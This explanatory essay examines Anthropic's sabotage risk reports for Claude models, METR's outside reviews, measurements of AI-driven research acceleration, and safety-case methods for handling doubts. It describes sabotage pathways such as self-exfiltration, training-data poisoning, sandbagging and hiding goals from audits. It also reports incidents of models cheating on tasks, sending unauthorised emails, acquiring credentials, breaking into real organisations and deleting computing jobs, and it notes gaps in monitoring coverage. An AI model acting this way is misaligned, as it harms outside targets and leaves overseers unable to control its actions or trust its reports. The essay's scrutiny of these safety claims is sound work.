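| Hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate, moderate | Strong | Moderate |
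| Leaking Anthropic's secrets | Rare, easy | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside server and operating there | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic for a long period | Moderate, difficult | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderate | Strong | Moderate |

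Opus 4 shows no lasting dangerous goals, which is more reassuring the more often a pathway would require it to misbehave. If a pathway requires difficult actions, Anthropic expects the model to fail clumsily enough that somebody would notice. For instance, it thinks an attempt by Opus 4 to copy itself to outside computers would very likely be obvious from its written reasoning. Anthropic is less comfortable about what would happen afterwards, because in tests where a copy was already running outside with altered instructions, Opus 4 was very likely to keep pursuing the goals those instructions set.

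Some ratings depend on how Anthropic worked in 2025. People still took part in every critical piece of safety research, so Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time an experiment took. It expected this argument to weaken as it automated more of the research.

A leak would take only one easy action, so it requires neither persistence nor skill. Anthropic called leaks the least well-mitigated pathway and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. It accepted this risk because a leak is far from being a catastrophe. Anthropic counts leaks as a catastrophic risk only on the assumption that its own success makes AI safer, which means that losing its competitive advantage would make the world more dangerous.

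There was little direct evidence on leaks. Anthropic ran 11 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, the model came across documents that seemed to expose serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and it never leaked anything. By the 3/n bound, 110 runs without a leak can't rule out a leak rate of up to about 2.7% in such situations. The true upper bound is probably higher, because ten repeats of one scenario aren't ten independent trials.

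All nine ratings for lack of motive depend on the same claim about the model's goals. If the audit missed a lasting dangerous goal, all nine would be wrong. The nine verdicts of low risk are therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

Anthropic doesn't believe that its list of pathways is complete, or that anyone understands the possible pathways deeply. It argues that the evidence it gives for the listed pathways would also largely cover any severe pathway it left out. That seems reasonable for a pathway that requires long plans or sustained deception, but much less so for one that takes a single easy step, such as a leak.

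### What "very low" and "not negligible" commit Anthropic to

Anthropic does not assign a probability to "very low" because, it says, nobody understands the pathways well enough for the team to agree on a precise estimate.

The report does give rough estimates of how much certain improvements would reduce the risk. An automated monitor that covered most internal use and could step in to stop a model could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. Monitoring tools that staff could easily add to experimental agents might halve it. Without an estimate of the current risk, though, readers can't tell how much these improvements are worth. If the risk of contributing to a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000, a tenfold cut would lower it by 9 in 10,000. If it was 1 in 10 million, the same cut would lower it by 9 in 100 million. The first reduction would justify ten thousand times as much spending as the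 second.

Anthropic called the risk "not negligible", so it kept analyzing the pathways instead of screening them out. It also listed ten projects that would give it more assurance, including better monitoring, more alignment training, and regular audits of who uses the company's computers and for what. Anthropic describes the list as mainly an aid to setting internal priorities. The list has no owners or deadlines, although the company was already expanding one project, the automated review of code changes. Calling the risk "not negligible" therefore commits Anthropic to very little beyond continuing to justify its assessment.

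In the public version of the argument, Anthropic removed details of how it trains models and filters their data, its estimate of how far Opus 4 had been scaled up from its predecessor, and one of the reasons for thinking sandbagging was unlikely to do much harm. It had rated that reason weak, so the verdict presumably doesn't depend on it.

### When the verdict stops applying

Anthropic was more specific about what would reopen its decision. It listed the claims on which the verdict depends and, beside each one, a circumstance that would call the claim into doubt. The verdict would need another look if, for example:

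- a new method let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests, and the improvement looked genuine;
- Anthropic used a new model in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applied and fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of what it did;
- a model did nearly all the work in some critical area of safety research, with no expert routinely checking it closely;
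- a new model went through at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the last one covered.

An outsider with the right access could check most of these, but no one could check a verdict of "very low". They are also better than a review date alone because they are tied to the events that would make the argument fail.

Before publishing, Anthropic applied the conditions to its newer models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, because Sonnet was more capable and both were better at recognising tests. Anthropic had released both before it finished the pilot, so the verdict no longer covered the company's newest models when it was published.

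### What two teams of reviewers found

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot report with access to all the information its main authors had. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the review. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the pilot, the team checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results, and wrote what was essentially a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

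METR, the outside reviewer, has no financial relationship with Anthropic. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the report's full text on 20 August 2025, along with a draft of the internal review, samples of data from the alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below its threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a questionnaire about facts relevant to the argument. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview when it wrote the review. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up the model.

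One question was whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that might discourage it from writing down bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that it may not have been. This matters because all three sabotage tests used the model's written reasoning to catch it. Anthropic attributed the mistake, which its own drafting had missed, to internal miscommunication. It revised the pilot and trained its next models with less of this pressure.

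Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was too clumsy to deceive on complex tasks. METR's main objection was that hiding a bad goal might not be a complex task. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to leave certain thoughts out of its reasoning, or to recognise a test immediately, without any plotting. If so, a model could score very poorly on SHADE-Arena and still hide a bad goal from the audit. METR thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule this out.

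Several other arguments also looked weak to METR:

- **Cheating.** Anthropic had trained the model not to cheat on coding tasks, and worried that it might have learned to conceal cheating instead. It expected a concealing model to stop mentioning its cheating faster than it stopped cheating. Both fell together, which Anthropic took as reassuring. METR didn't think it was obvious which should fall faster.
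- **Practice audits.** In two exercises, auditors had found odd behaviours that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. METR pointed out that these behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them revealed little about whether auditors would find rare or subtle ones.
- **Difficulty ratings.** Anthropic hadn't explained why sabotaging research or poisoning training data would be hard. METR noted that this depends heavily on the company's precautions, and that without any precautions it might already be possible.

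METR's published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of the issues in that draft. METR still agreed with the verdict because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had behaved well, though both reasons get weaker with each new model.

METR also described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" later on. No one seems to have objected to this in 2025. Ten months later, Anthropic used the two phrases for two different ratings.

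### Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it expected future models to approach the threshold for automated AI research, so it promised sabotage risk reports for its future frontier models. It delivered the first on 11 February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to an announcement quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*. Anthropic again judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible".

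The later report changed the argument, cutting the list of pathways to eight and dropping leaks. In the pilot, Anthropic had said that leaks were the pathway furthest from direct catastrophic harm, which may be why it dropped them, but it had also called them the least well-mitigated. Readers comparing the two reports need an explanation where the entry is missing, because otherwise a poorly mitigated failure mode can drop off the list unnoticed.

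Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6, when told to, was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In the pilot, failure at such tasks had helped support the claim that the model couldn't hide what it was doing. Anthropic called the new result concerning but didn't think it undermined its other conclusions. It later told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model was probably worse at these tasks than the published score suggested. This slightly reassured METR about the model but left METR slightly more worried about undiscovered flaws in the other experiments.

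METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall verdict but rates several of the supporting claims as weak. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic relied on scenarios generated by other AI models, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of them as artificial. Good behaviour in those scenarios would then be weak evidence unless Anthropic also studied how often the model recognised them and how that affected its behaviour.

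METR had also seen misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught. When it measured how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it used different equipment and checks for the two models. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Anthropic had itself recorded unauthorised actions. NDTV quotes it as saying that the model sent emails without permission to finish a task and aggressively acquired login credentials. None of this is close to a catastrophe, but METR took it as a sign that there might be other misbehaviour nobody had found.

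METR's other large objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Anthropic based its judgement that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could make the model able to do so within three months. Three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have had good reasons, but METR noted that being singled out for questions could have put pressure on them. A log that recorded only the final "0 of 16" would have omitted these changed answers, which were the most informative part of the survey.

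Anthropic revised the document on 3 March, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its second review. METR (2026) recommends reading its first review, because it covers what Anthropic originally submitted. Anthropic could have vetoed either review, but in practice METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details but not block publication.

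### What a few weeks without an incident can show

METR wrote that it would have been less confident in the verdict if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities. It is unclear how much a record like that supports a claim about rare events.

Suppose the model had been in use for four weeks. The 3/n bound works for time too, with the length of the quiet period in place of the number of trials. At the same 95% confidence, four weeks without a major incident rule out rates above

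3 / (4 weeks) = 0.75 a week, or 39 major incidents a year.

Counting conversations instead of weeks makes the evidence look much stronger but doesn't change the yearly bound. If people had held 100 million conversations with the model, the rate would be below 3 incidents per 100 million conversations. At that pace there would be 1.3 billion conversations a year, so the bound would still be 39 incidents a year.

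Four weeks without a major incident are still evidence against some worries about Opus 4.6. Someone who gave a 10% chance to the theory that the model causes a major incident every four weeks on average should lower it to about 4%. If the theory is that it causes one every ten years, the same four weeks should lower the 10% only to 9.9%. Both calculations assume that people would notice the incident immediately. Sabotage in Anthropic's sense contributes to a later catastrophe, so those weeks would have looked the same if a model had poisoned training data in February.

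The part of METR's sentence about demonstrations is more convincing. Many users were trying to get as much as they could out of Opus 4.6, and many of them would gladly have publicized a surprising result. If the model could have done months of research unaided, somebody would probably have shown it within weeks. Public use therefore provides some of the evidence METR had complained was missing about what the model couldn't do, but much less evidence about what goals it might have.

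This kind of evidence also arrives too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model. Anthropic had planned from the start to publish its sabotage report shortly after launching Opus 4.6.

### From "very low" to "low"

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes reports on several kinds of catastrophic risk. A new edition comes out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and Anthropic can publish updates in between. The February edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covered sabotage among other threats. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report's separate section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion.

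| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

In its April rating, Anthropic said that the risk had gone up but kept the same label. A label without a number can stay the same even when the risk grows a lot. If "very low" covered everything below 1 in 1,000, the risk could grow nearly ten thousand times from 1 in 10 million without requiring a new label.

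Anthropic also wrote on 7 April that it needed to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had an achievable path to doing so. Three days later it narrowed the second claim to having a path to significant improvement on "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified" in the model. The correction was sensible, because a developer can't know whether it can fix a problem it hasn't found.

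The August report, published on the 14th, covered Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

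Another test carried more weight, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security aspects. In late July, AISI ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with their normal safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets without being told to. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project it had chosen by mistake.

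Anthropic raised the rating before it had read AISI's transcripts, and it acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". So the change was a precaution, with a rough allowance for the chance that those arguments were mistaken. It would have been more useful if Anthropic had said how large the allowance was, because a reader who accepts every step of the argument arrives at a different rating from the published one.

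The argument had become more formal by then. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on LessWrong, explains that Anthropic splits misalignment into kinds, such as misbehaviour it already knows about and hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. The risk from each kind is then roughly

chance that it exists × harm it would do × chance that nobody stops it.

For known misbehaviour, Anthropic rates the first factor high, because it has seen examples, and the other two low. But these verbal ratings can't be multiplied into a precise probability. If "low" can mean anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the product of two lows can be anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

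Anthropic rates the harm low because it finds the known misbehaviour concerning but not catastrophic, and thinks the models were only trying to do well at their tasks. That explanation offers limited reassurance. Anthropic's pilot report based much of its reassurance on the absence of lasting dangerous goals, but a model can attack outsiders to complete a task without having such goals, and models try to complete tasks almost everywhere people use them.

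Most of the remaining claims rely on the assumption that the models are unlikely to be able to secretly undermine Anthropic's oversight. If that's true, then Anthropic having seen no covert sabotage is good evidence that there isn't any. The LessWrong author finds many of the arguments "hand-wavy" and is unsatisfied with the argument about pathways missing from the list, because it amounts to Anthropic having tried hard to think of others.

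Even an honest model's misbehavior can go undetected if nobody is monitoring it. According to the security post, all the cyber incidents behind the new rating occurred in a type of traffic that Anthropic's monitors read only a tiny sample of. If 100 exchanges are misaligned, a monitor that reads one exchange in a thousand at random has about a 90% chance of missing all of them.

Anthropic also described an agent that deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who had started it, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this. In a separate case, involving misuse rather than sabotage, filters for dangerous biology had been off for contractors for eleven months. The same setting had turned off the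 log of what the filters would have caught, so the log showed no problems. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

To its credit, Anthropic published all this. Readers can learn more about the risk from these incidents than from the change of adjective, and unlike the rating "low", the incidents can be compared with the next report.

Axios reports that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly despite the higher rating. Keeping Model 2 in-house may not reduce the sabotage risk much, because the pilot report attributed a substantial share of that risk to Anthropic's own use of its models. Without a release, nobody can draw on weeks of public use when judging what Model 2 can do.

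On a three-to-six-month schedule, the next report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the August edition covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic did take account of AISI's later test, but Mowshowitz thinks a month's delay has become quite long at the current pace. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside review of these reports. It had not asked for one, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also notes, and Mowshowitz wants it to do so next time.

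## Anthropic's verdict on automated research and METR's objection

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated four catastrophic threats. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and for known chemical and biological weapons, and "low", with substantial uncertainty, for novel chemical and biological weapons. It rated the fourth threat, AI that automates scientific research and development, "very low" without a similar qualification. Of the four, this is the closest to a risk screened out as too unlikely to act on, and Anthropic gave it five pages, compared with 45 for sabotage.

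It was also the threat that Anthropic thought most likely to transform the world, with stakes that could be several times those of any other threat in the report. If so, even a very small probability would mean more expected harm from this threat than from any other. In May 2026, METR published a review that agreed with the verdict but found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it.

### From the threat to "very low"

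The threat comes from AI that can do most or all of the research in fields such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. An authoritarian government that got far enough ahead could gain a lasting military advantage and better surveillance of its citizens. If the AI had dangerous goals, it could pursue them with technology it had invented, and people might lose control of civilization. AI that improved AI could also speed up progress so much that many other risks would follow. Anthropic's staff had no agreed probability for these outcomes, but thought them at least plausible once AI could automate nearly everything people do to advance these fields.

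Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little of this risk can be set out in four steps:

1. The danger arises when a model can fully automate research in a key field.
2. AI research can stand in for the other fields as an early indicator.
3. Opus 4.6 can't replace even an entry-level AI researcher, so it is far from automating everything Anthropic's researchers do.
4. The risk from Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models is therefore very low, and would be even if every developer had similar models and practices.

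This is an inability argument, so it doesn't depend on safeguards. The third step gives it some margin for error, because a model that could do a junior researcher's job might still be far from able to run a laboratory.

By February, though, most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support that step. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems, which left some room for improvement, but it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another, based on projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, it scored 0.613. The designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so the result didn't rule it out, though it didn't prove equivalence either. In the system card published with the model, Anthropic wrote that most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for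 ruling out" the next level of autonomy, as quoted by LifeArchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. The marketing blog SmarterX quotes a further admission that ruling it out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had two other kinds of evidence. It tracked how fast its models were improving and found roughly steady exponential progress over the past year, but had low confidence in that finding. It also had the survey of 16 employees, which became the main support for the argument. Staff said that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage an ambiguous task for a week and didn't know the organization well enough to set priorities. They estimated that it made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

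### Nine objections

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review and some of its data on the pace of progress. METR's original review raised nine objections.

| Objection | METR's rating | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The most sceptical answer on offer was "<50% chance" | Significant | Evidence |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Evidence |
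| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Evidence |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Evidence |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged a "no" | Minor | Evidence |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Evidence |
| Anthropic slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest" | Minor | Evidence |
| Anthropic didn't argue that AI research is an early indicator for other fields | Significant | Inference |
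| AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it | Significant | Definition of the risk |

The crucial survey question was whether modest improvements to the software around Opus 4.6 could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 30% chance, they would all have chosen "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Replacing a junior researcher is well short of causing a catastrophe, so a 30% chance of that might be compatible with a very low risk of catastrophe. But Anthropic would then have needed to show how large the gap was. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

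METR's earlier randomized trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had led it to doubt that people answer such questions accurately. It especially doubted that people could judge the most a model they had barely used could do with better tools. A larger sample wouldn't fix this if everybody made the same mistake, which may be why METR treated the small sample as a minor issue.

Anthropic's title for the survey included "ASL 4", the safety level above the one that applied to Opus 4.6. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs in ruling that level in or out. It then introduced the key table as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could plausibly have influenced the answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people Anthropic followed up with, but it had seen only summaries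 of those conversations.

METR's objection about other fields would remain even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic chose AI research because it understood that field best, which makes progress there easier to measure but doesn't mean that AI will automate it first. A model might become dangerously good at research on cyberattacks while still being a poor junior AI researcher. METR thought Anthropic's assumption was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument, such as one comparing models with human experts in several fields. METR hadn't investigated the question deeply because it lacked expertise in some of those fields.

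METR's objection to the definition of the risk seems the most important. It imagined AI that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyzes the results, while people still choose the direction of the research. Since people are still involved, this isn't full automation. But suppose their decisions take up 10% of the time a project needs today, and AI makes the other 90% almost instantaneous. Projects would then take a tenth as long, and research would go

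1 / 0.1 = 10 times as fast.

That could cause much of the harm Anthropic was worried about, yet the first step of its argument would not count it as dangerous.

Anthropic used a wider definition elsewhere in the same section. Its recommendations for the industry apply to AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models couldn't do either, but it argued almost entirely about full automation. Its main evidence on dramatic acceleration was the finding that progress was steady, and it had low confidence in that finding.

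### Why METR still agreed

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it relied heavily on evidence from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests of the model. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months by then, with no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence useful but not sufficient.

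METR says it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the report, and it might have rated some of its objections "critical", its most serious category. Even with the outside evidence, it remained "uncertain" about one claim in the argument, that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to make the risk low.

Public use of Opus 4.6 is much weaker evidence about acceleration than about full automation, because outsiders had little chance of noticing if the model was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

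### What Anthropic agreed to change

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assessed the Risk Report as it then stood, and the updated version took into account two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

The first correction concerned one of the five people Anthropic had followed up with, who had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people said "unlikely" and one never said. The second correction added the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements.

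The updated review therefore had two fewer objections, leaving four significant and three minor ones. Anthropic planned to describe the survey more accurately, but the survey would still be the main evidence. Neither correction addressed the other fields or acceleration. METR advises readers to use the original review.

Anthropic had also said that its future Risk Reports would have to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR accepted this condition, but it has the same gap as the argument, because it wouldn't clearly apply to a model that tripled the speed of research without being able to do all of it. Both versions of the review also exclude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic had announced three weeks before METR delivered them.

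### What "leads 26%" measures

In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. One of its new measurements was of research judgement, which staff had said Opus 4.6 lacked. In 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, Anthropic's best model picked a better next research step than a person had.

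In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's measure, 26% of its AI research was at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

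The index is based on Slack messages and other work records instead of a survey, so it avoids some of METR's objections. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they could be wrong in ways that people would not be. The index also measures who does the work, which isn't the same as how fast the work gets done. If Claude made the 26% that it leads instantaneous and had no effect on the rest, research would go

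1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

If Claude instead halved the time needed for 90% of the work, the speedup would be

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2) ≈ 1.8.

The same index is compatible with either result, so Anthropic needs to measure the pace of progress separately.

### Had AI doubled the pace?

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. This partly answers METR's objection about the definition, since Anthropic was now comparing acceleration with a specific amount. But it is much less reassuring than the February statement. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the same system card that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5.

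METR examined the question from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, and published its results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. It estimated, though very uncertainly, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

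If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, then AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

That is consistent with Anthropic's finding that AI hadn't doubled the pace. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.44, so METR's data don't rule out a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She and Anthropic could agree on a figure of 1.7 and still disagree about whether that counts as dramatic.

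The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and including other companies' models reduces it to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier research might be slower.

METR's doubts about surveys look better justified than they did in May. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured rate of progress had only about doubled. Some of that gap could be real, because work that AI doesn't speed up limits overall progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June. Either way, the employees' estimate is a poor measure of the pace of progress, and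 METR treated it as very weak evidence.

The November findings also show the limits of the outside evidence that METR relied on in May. The recent acceleration depends heavily on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

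### What the later evidence repaired

These measurements largely replace the survey. METR had recommended tracking more direct signs of progress, and both METR and Anthropic have now done so. The measurements also address acceleration, but they undermine Anthropic's original argument because it can no longer point to steady progress. None of them compares AI research with biology or cyberwarfare, so Anthropic still needs to justify its assumption about other fields.

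As its models get better at research, Anthropic will have to base more of its case on safeguards, which played no part in the February argument. In September it published figures for its most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any time. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50. Nearly all of this oversight therefore depends on AI, which Anthropic would have to show is reliable.

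Outsiders can't check much of the new evidence. Anthropic made no redactions to METR's review in May, but in November it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The concern about other developers is serious because faster progress is part of the risk, but the redactions also mean that the public has to rely on METR's judgement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, had already warned that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

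McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy. To answer METR's main objection, Anthropic would have to say how much acceleration it considers dangerous, and what it will do if its models produce that much acceleration while people still choose the experiments.

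## How researchers recorded doubts in a cyber misuse safety case

METR listed its objections to Anthropic's argument about automated research, but that leaves open what a developer has to do about each one. Researchers have worked through that problem in detail for a hypothetical model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted a safety case for such a model in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much confidence such a case deserves in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

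### The 2024 template

Goemans and colleagues offer a template that developers could use to argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They didn't test a model, so the template isn't evidence about any real system. It divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, which don't.

For conventional attacks, the developer works down from a threat to a test score:

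1. It picks the least demanding ways of doing serious harm. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. It chooses tasks that can stand in for the real attack, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a target system.
3. It measures how well people at different levels of skill do on these tasks without the model.
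4. It tests whether the model raises the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up.

If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones. The developer also has to show that its testers got the best performance they could out of the model, and that the model didn't do badly on purpose.

Tests can't rule out novel attacks, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. The half of the inability argument that covers novel attacks therefore depends on safeguards. Feakins and colleagues criticize this half because the template places evidence directly under the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument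 to connect them.

The template no longer fits the strongest models, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have already broken into real organisations. Goemans and colleagues focused mainly on how much a model adds to a person's skill, and in 2024 they called attacks by AI systems acting alone speculative. But a model that can break into a company on its own can presumably do so for an amateur who asks, unless something prevents it. Its developer needs to argue either that safeguards would stop the model (a control argument) or that the model could do harm but won't (a trustworthiness argument). Barrett and colleagues expected developers to need these stronger arguments as models improved. The method for handling doubts is still useful because people can doubt these arguments in the same way.

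### What Assurance 2.0 requires

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems in general. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to search for defeaters and to record the ones they have answered.

A defeater records a doubt about a claim. The doubt may be that the claim is false, that the evidence for it is weak, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support it. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. This holds even if investigators have looked into the doubt and couldn't settle it.

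If investigators refute the defeater, the claim regains its support. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. The developer can also accept a residual doubt after judging the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults. The designers may have good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission, but three faults could still occur, so they have to consider how likely that is and how bad it would be. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that people make such judgements consciously and record them in the safety case.

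### One doubt, from objection to acceptance

Barrett and colleagues expanded the part of the template about novel attacks, which goes some way towards supplying the argument that Feakins and colleagues found missing. All the details are invented. The developer claims that it could detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline within seven days:

1 day to detect it + 5 days to revise the safety case + 1 day to shut the model down.

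The safety case also claims that no novel attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after it was detected, and concludes that an attack using its model wouldn't either.

A reviewer now raises a defeater by pointing out that some novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks and that attackers try to avoid detection. This casts doubt on the evidence that monitoring would catch every novel attack within a day. The one-day claim therefore loses its support, as do the seven-day claim and the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

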